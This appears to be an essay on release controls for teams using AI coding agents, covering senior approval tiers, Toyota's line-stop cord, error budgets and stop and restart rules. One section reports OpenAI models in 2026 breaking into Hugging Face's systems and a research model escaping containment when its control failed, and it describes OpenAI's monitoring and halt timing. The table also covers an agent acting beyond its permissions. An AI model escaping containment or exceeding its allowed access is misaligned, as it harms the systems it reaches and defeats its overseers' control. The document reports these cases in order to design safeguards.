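Suppose five engineers each submit eight AI-written changes a day, and one senior engineer must approve all 40. If the senior engineer can spare two hours, each change gets three minutes. The changes all wait for one person instead of several, and that person will probably approve most of them on trust. If only Tier 1 changes need senior approval, and there are four a day, each gets half an hour.

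The extra approval also has to come from someone with the right knowledge. A mid-level engineer who wrote the original code may be the person who remembers why the payment service reuses its reference number. A senior engineer from another team would have more authority but might not see the fault. A second approver can even make the first less careful if each assumes the other has read the change properly.

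A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also gives engineers a reason to hide their use of AI, as some Linux contributors did. It might miss an engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice without submitting AI-written code. The reported reset avoided both problems by covering all changes to the chosen systems.

Senior sign-off could still help even if the reviewer reads little of the code. An engineer who has to explain a change to a respected colleague may submit fewer and smaller changes, and the colleague may find it easier to refuse one. But the benefit is likely to shrink as the number of approvals grows. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer argued in June that human approval breaks down under repetition.

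To test whether the rule adds scrutiny or only delay, a company can plant comparable faults before and after introducing it. If reviewers catch a larger share of the faults afterwards, the rule adds scrutiny. If they catch the same share and changes take longer to merge, it only adds delay.

### The right to halt the line

A reviewer can refuse a single change, but some problems warrant stopping a release, or all releases. Toyota has long let assembly workers stop the production line in its car factories. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. If the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. Most pulls don't stop the line, so workers can ask for help with little disruption.

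John Shook, who worked for Toyota on its joint venture with General Motors in California, described the effect in *How to Change a Culture* (2010). The factory had been one of General Motors' worst before it closed in 1982. It reopened two years later under Toyota's management, with many of the same workers, who could now stop the line. Within about a year its quality was the best in General Motors. Toyota had also changed the training, how work was organised and relations with the union, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the cord.

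People use such a right only if they can be wrong without being punished, and they may often be wrong. Suppose that delaying the retry change by a day costs the shop $300 in sales, and that releasing it with a double-charging fault costs $3,000 a day in refunds, support work and lost customers. If a day is long enough to find out whether the fault exists, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. Engineers can therefore be right to stop even if nearly nine in ten of their stops reveal no fault.

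### Error budgets

With an error budget, work stops when the budget runs out, without anyone having to act on a doubt. The budget is the amount of failure that the team's reliability target allows. A service with a target of 99.9% may be down for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. A six-hour outage uses up more than eight months' budget.

Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) gives an example policy in which a team whose service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. After a six-hour outage, releases would therefore stop for about four weeks, until the outage falls outside that period, rather than for eight months.

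Under a budget, the number of changes a team may release also depends on their quality. Suppose the payment team releases 1,000 changes a month, and one in 1,000 causes a 30-minute outage. The team can expect about 30 minutes of downtime a month, which is within its budget of 43.2 minutes. If coding agents triple the number of changes and the fault rate stays the same, expected downtime rises to 90 minutes. To stay within the budget, the team would have to roughly halve the fault rate or the length of outages, or release fewer changes.

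Error budgets are poor protection against rare but serious harm. If the payment team counted failed charges instead of minutes, a 99.9% target would allow 3,000 failures among the three million charges in a month. At 100 double charges a day, the fault alone would take 30 days to use up that allowance. Customers would mind 3,000 double charges more than 3,000 failed payments that they could retry. An error budget therefore can't replace the automatic stop after a single double charge.

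### Who may stop work and what has to happen before it restarts

Stopping should need one person, and restarting should need evidence. The rules below would suit the payment team.

| Trigger | Who may stop work | What stops | What the team must learn before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubt about an unmerged change | Anyone on the team, including support staff | That merge | The answer to the doubt, ideally from a test |
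| Two successful charges for one order | The release system, or the engineer on call | The release, which goes back to the old version | How it happened, who paid twice, and which test now catches it |
| Error budget used up | The release system, under a rule agreed in advance | All releases except urgent repairs | Which failures used the budget and how to prevent more |
| A coding agent acting outside its permissions | Anyone who notices | All of that agent's sessions | What it changed, and whether the new limits hold |

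The engineer who instructed the agent shouldn't decide when to restart, because that engineer has an interest in finishing the work. For the payment change, the person responsible for the service could allow the release to resume once the repaired code passes the new test and the team has found every affected customer. The team should also look for other changes that copied the faulty retry loop.

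Sometimes a team can't find the cause of the problem that made it stop. If it insists on a full explanation, it may never restart, and people will learn to avoid stopping. If a repeat would do little harm, the team could resume at 1% of traffic, with an alert for the original problem and a date for the next decision.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has recently applied stopping rules to research across the company. It paused the training and testing of AI models rather than code merges, but it also had to decide who may stop work and what must be in place before work resumes.

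After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed work one workload at a time, under new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

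OpenAI also introduced a rule that when its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Most organisations instead let work continue until somebody proves there is a problem. The payment team could adopt OpenAI's rule for double-charge alerts, because checking two charges against one order takes minutes.

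A second pause followed in September after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the control meant to stop it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any such frontier training run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now.

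OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central halt system, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if it goes down. Reaching a decision can take much longer, because OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to investigate. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the concern is detected.

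All these details come from OpenAI, which chose when to stop and resume. They show that a company under intense competition can halt valuable work, but outsiders can't check whether it learned enough before restarting. The September failure is also a reason for software teams to test their own stop controls regularly.

### How pressure to ship weakens the rules

Under a deadline, people are more likely to work around a stopping rule than to abolish it openly. They may rate a Tier 1 change as Tier 2, call a new feature an urgent repair, or raise the threshold for an alert that keeps interrupting releases. Each exception can look reasonable, and the person asking for it may be right about the harm a delay would do. O'Reilly warns that the system has already failed if product managers can override a rating whenever a date is tight, and advises settling this with them before the first deadline.

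Targets can do the same damage less visibly. If a company sets a goal of doubling merged changes, as the firm in He and colleagues' study did, every stop counts against the person who calls it. This hurts the engineer immediately, and the customers who would have been charged twice never learn that someone protected them.

Teams need exceptions, because a frozen release may contain the repair that customers are waiting for. They can keep exceptions from becoming routine by requiring a named person outside the project to approve each one, with the reason and an expiry date in the audit trail. A month later, someone should check what happened to the changes approved this way.

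The number of stops is also informative, as long as nobody makes it a target. If a team has had several incidents in six months and nobody has halted a release on suspicion, its members may not believe they are allowed to. A manager can check by asking the newest engineer and the support worker what they would do if they had a doubt at five o'clock on launch day.
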